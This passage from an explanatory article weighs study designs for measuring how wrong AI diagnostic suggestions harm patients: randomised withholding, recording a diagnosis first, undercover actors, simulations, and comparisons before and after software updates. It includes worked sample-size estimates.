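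The software may change before the trial ends. If researchers freeze it, as the Kenyan team did with the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, clinics may no longer use that version by the time the result is published. If researchers allow updates, the result is an average over several versions. That average may still be useful to a clinic that intends to install every update, but it can't show which version caused an injury.

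It is also unclear which outcome is best to measure for a tool that advises on any illness. Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) write in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* that diagnostic performance in real practice has no well-defined measure, and that errors seldom lead to death or a hospital stay. The Kenyan researchers add that measures specific to one disease would miss most of what a general tool does. Their own outcome, treatment failure, covers every illness but includes many failures that no software could have caused or prevented.

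A narrower outcome excludes such unrelated failures, so a trial needs fewer patients. In the table above, detecting the same difference of half an injury per 1,000 patients requires 1,250,000 patients per group when the background rate is 20 per 1,000, but only 78,000 when it is 1 per 1,000. The narrower outcome still has to include the injuries that wrong advice causes, and a general tool could cause them in any part of medicine.

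### What a null result can hide

A trial measures only the net effect of the software, which is the number of bad outcomes it causes minus the number it prevents. The central estimate in the Kenyan trial was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients in the AI group. The software could have prevented five and caused none, or prevented 15 and caused ten. The overall rates alone rule out very little, since the software could in principle have caused every failure in the AI group, about 22 per 1,000.

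A trial can therefore produce a null result even if clinicians often switch to wrong diagnoses, and even if those switches often injure patients, as long as correct suggestions prevent about as many injuries. A larger trial would measure *a* − *b* more precisely but would not measure *a* and *b* separately.

The Kenyan trial's result is also uncertain because its confidence interval included both a benefit and a small harm. The researchers warn against taking the lack of a difference as proof of safety, because they had not decided in advance how much harm would be acceptable.

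A hospital deciding only whether to buy the software may need only the net effect. It needs to know *a* separately if it wants to reduce the injuries while keeping the benefits, or if the injured patients are not the ones who benefit.

### Separating the harm from the benefit

Five kinds of study could provide parts of the harm chain that vignettes and ordinary trials leave out.

| Design | Terms it can estimate | Terms it leaves out |
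|---|---|---|
| Withholding suggestions at random in live care, but logging them for every patient | e, c and s, and u × h if the trial is very large | u and h separately |
| Recording the clinician's diagnosis before the advice appears in live care | c and s, and e if experts check the suggestions | u and h, unless researchers follow the patients |
| Sending unannounced standardised patients | c and s at work, and part of u | e and h |
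| Simulating consultations with a natural error rate | c and s | u and h |
| Comparing care before and after a software update | The change in e, and c × s for the errors that changed | Usually u and h |

The most informative study is a trial in which the software runs for every patient but shows its suggestion for only a random half. Experts decide which suggestions were wrong, without knowing which ones the clinician saw. Researchers compare the two groups only among patients for whom the suggestion was wrong, so that the benefits of correct suggestions don't hide the harm from wrong ones. Cusacovich and colleagues used this design in simulated consultations. The earlier Kenyan study by Korom and colleagues also recorded alerts that control clinicians never saw, so the design is technically possible in a working clinic.

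In the invented example from the harm chain, the suggestion is wrong in 8% of consultations. In those consultations, clinicians would be right 60% of the time without the suggestion and 48% of the time after seeing it. To detect this difference, a trial would need about 270 patients with wrong suggestions in each group, which means about 3,300 patients per group in total. The Kenyan trial had more than 4,600 per group. Even after allowing for clustering, a trial of roughly that size could measure how often wrong suggestions cause misdiagnoses in real care.

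Measuring injuries would still require a much larger trial. In the example, 0.6% of patients with a wrong suggestion are injured because of it. If 2.0% of these patients would have had a bad outcome anyway, researchers have to distinguish 2.0% from 2.6%. That takes about 9,800 patients with wrong suggestions per group, so each group needs about 122,000 patients, a tenth of the 1,250,000 needed when the analysis includes all patients. Experts could review only the records of the patients with bad outcomes, about 5,000, and a random sample of the others.

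Dividing the rise in injuries by the fall in correct diagnoses would then give u × h, the chance that an error goes undetected and injures the patient. In the example, this is 0.6% ÷ 12%, or 5%.

The method has two weaknesses. First, suggestions are hard to judge, because the true diagnosis often remains uncertain in general practice and knowing how a patient fared may influence the experts' judgment. Second, suggestions depend on what the clinician types, and clinicians may type something different after seeing a suggestion. Researchers would therefore have to compare the first suggestion for each patient, generated before the clinician saw any.

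### The ethics of withholding and delaying

Researchers can justify a trial that withholds the software from some patients only while they are uncertain whether it helps, which is easiest before a hospital adopts it. They can't plant errors in live care, so the trial has to rely on errors the software makes on its own.

Even so, withholding alerts can have serious consequences. One of the deaths in the study by Korom and colleagues followed alerts that a control clinician never saw. A trial could protect patients by showing the most urgent alerts to all clinicians, but this would also remove the most dangerous cases from the comparison, including those in which an urgent alert is wrong.

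Hospitals have already withheld alerts from randomly chosen patients. Taj and colleagues describe a 2022 trial in an American emergency department in which 598 patients with sepsis received either standard care or care with a machine-learning warning and an automatic message to a pharmacist. Patients in the warning group got antibiotics after 2.3 hours on average, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The trial tested warnings, not suggested diagnoses, but a hospital could test those with the same kind of random allocation.

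Randomising patients means each clinician works both with and without the software, so differences between clinicians matter less. But clinicians may apply what they learned from the software's suggestions for one patient to the next patient. The Kenyan researchers randomised clinicians instead because they thought clinicians could not realistically alternate without this happening.

A milder option is to delay the suggestion. The software could show it immediately for half the patients, and for the rest only after the clinician has written a diagnosis but before treatment begins. Every patient would then get whatever benefit the software offers. But a delayed suggestion can still mislead, so comparing the two groups would show the effect of timing, not the total harm.

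### Asking for a diagnosis first

A clinic could also ask clinicians to record a diagnosis before seeing each AI suggestion, without randomising anyone. The software would store the first diagnosis, its own suggestion and the final diagnosis. If experts later established the true diagnosis, researchers could count how often clinicians switched to or from it, as they do in before-and-after vignettes. The first notes in the Kenyan safety review by Agweyu and colleagues partly served this purpose.

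Asking doctors for a preliminary diagnosis before showing them suggestions may change the effect that researchers want to measure. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* with 297 British general practitioners (GPs), who each diagnosed nine computer-simulated patients. A third had no help, a third saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking the patient any questions, and a third saw a list only after giving a preliminary diagnosis.

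| When GPs saw the list | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Never | 63% |
| Before asking questions | 69% |
| After a preliminary diagnosis | 65% |

Doctors reliably did better than with no help only when they saw the list early. The correct diagnosis was always on the full list, so the trial doesn't show how often doctors would switch to a wrong one. If doctors who have already committed to a diagnosis also resist bad suggestions, they will switch less often in clinics that ask for their diagnosis before showing suggestions. Researchers could test this by asking for the doctor's diagnosis first for a random half of patients and comparing final diagnoses between the two groups.

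Asking clinicians to record a diagnosis before they see the software's suggestion poses little risk to patients. However, it takes time, and it could reduce the software's benefit if earlier suggestions work better. It also creates a record of every correct diagnosis a clinician abandoned, which a lawyer or manager could use against them. Unless researchers promise to keep these records confidential, clinicians may write vague first diagnoses to protect themselves.

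### Actors in the waiting room

Unannounced standardised patients would test clinicians at work, with their usual queue and software. Researchers would first run many scripted cases through the software and keep those it gets wrong. Actors would then present these cases to clinicians who had the software switched on or off at random. Many clinicians would therefore face the same error without anyone having to plant it.

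The comparison would give c and the effect of the wrong suggestion under real working conditions. It could also give part of u if the actor returned for a follow-up visit or a colleague reviewed the notes. It couldn't give h, because the actor isn't ill, or e, because the researchers chose cases that the software gets wrong.

In the earlier studies, many clinicians agreed in advance to visits from hidden actors, which makes the deception easier to defend. The visits still take time from real patients, and actors must avoid injections, unnecessary scans and drugs. The clinic must also remove the false records afterwards.

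Actors can't imitate every illness, since they can describe chest pain but can't produce an abnormal X-ray or a low oxygen level. A language model may also not make the expected mistake, because clinicians describe the same case differently. Researchers would therefore have to log what each clinician saw and compare everyone assigned to the software with everyone assigned to work without it.

### Realistic simulations

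Simulations put no patients at risk and give researchers more control. For their 2017 study, Kostopoulou and colleagues set up a room in London as a GP's surgery, with a commercial record system and appointments every ten minutes. Each of 34 GPs saw six actors without diagnostic software and six others with it on another day. The GPs knew that the patients were actors. The software listed possible diagnoses as soon as a GP typed the reason for the visit, and reordered them as the GP entered symptoms.

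GPs made the correct diagnosis in 101 of 204 consultations without the software (49.5%) and in 119 of 204 with it (58.3%). They chose appropriate treatment or referral in 59.3% of consultations without the software and 66.2% with it. The researchers judged these choices by whether a wrong or late diagnosis could have harmed the patient, so this measure is a little closer to harm than diagnostic accuracy is.

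Practice could explain some of the improvement, because the session with the software always came second. Kostopoulou and colleagues rejected this explanation because accuracy did not rise significantly within either session. But they estimated that the odds of a correct diagnosis rose 10% with each case in the first session. If that rise was real and continued, six more cases would have increased the odds by 77%, more than the 41% they attribute to the software. The estimate is also compatible with no rise, so we can't tell from this study whether practice contributed.

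The simulated consultations used real rooms and actors, and GPs rated them about 4 out of 5 for realism. But the case mix was unrealistic, and nine of the GPs said they wouldn't expect to see so many serious or urgent cases in one session. The researchers and other GPs had also helped compile the lists of diagnoses for these particular cases, so the study can't be used to estimate how often such software would be wrong in practice.

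If a simulation uses ordinary cases and working software, researchers don't have to choose the error rate, but they need many consultations to observe enough errors. With the invented values of 8% for e and 60% for c, a clinician who would have been right sees a wrong suggestion in fewer than five of every 100 consultations. Measuring a 20% switching rate to within about six percentage points would take 200 such cases, and therefore nearly 4,200 consultations. At the London study's pace of six patients in a session of about three hours, those consultations would take about 2,100 hours of doctors' time.

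A cheaper version would randomly assign clinicians to AI suggestions with error rates of, say, 10%, 25% and 50%. If the switching rate hardly differed between the groups, researchers could use simple arithmetic to apply results from vignettes with many errors to practice. If the switching rate rose as errors became rarer, they could estimate how much such vignettes understate it. The ethical demands are modest. Researchers should tell participants afterwards which suggestions were wrong, so that nobody takes a false belief back to the clinic.

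### Before and after an update

Software updates change the suggestions that clinicians see without anyone planting an error. Suppose that an ECG program tends to mistake a harmless pattern for atrial fibrillation, and an update corrects this. The hospital can run both versions on its stored ECGs and pick out the patients whose ECGs only the old version mislabels. Doctors saw the false label for those tested before the update but not for those tested after it.

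If doctors recorded atrial fibrillation for 30% of these patients before the update and for 10% after it, the label probably accounts for about 20 of the 30 percentage points. Field records of accepted errors can't, on their own, show how many of those errors doctors would have made without the label. An update that introduces a new mistake allows the same comparison in reverse, and would test Paola Clauser's concern that radiologists who trust a program may overlook a decline in its performance.

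Other things may change at the same time as the software, such as staff training or the seasonal mix of patients. Comparing hospitals that update on different dates helps separate their effects from the software's. Taj and colleagues describe an American study of a warning system that 19 hospitals introduced at different times, covering almost 44,000 hospital stays. Deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% less common where the system was running than in hospitals still waiting for it. The order was not random, so differences between the hospitals could explain part of that figure. A company that releases an update in stages could randomize the order at little extra cost.

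This design also covers only the errors that an update changes, which may be the obvious ones that users complained about. It raises few ethical objections when the hospital would have installed the update anyway, but delaying the correction of a known dangerous error for a study would be wrong. If researchers reread old ECGs and find patients who are still taking anticoagulants because of a false label, they have to tell the patients' doctors.
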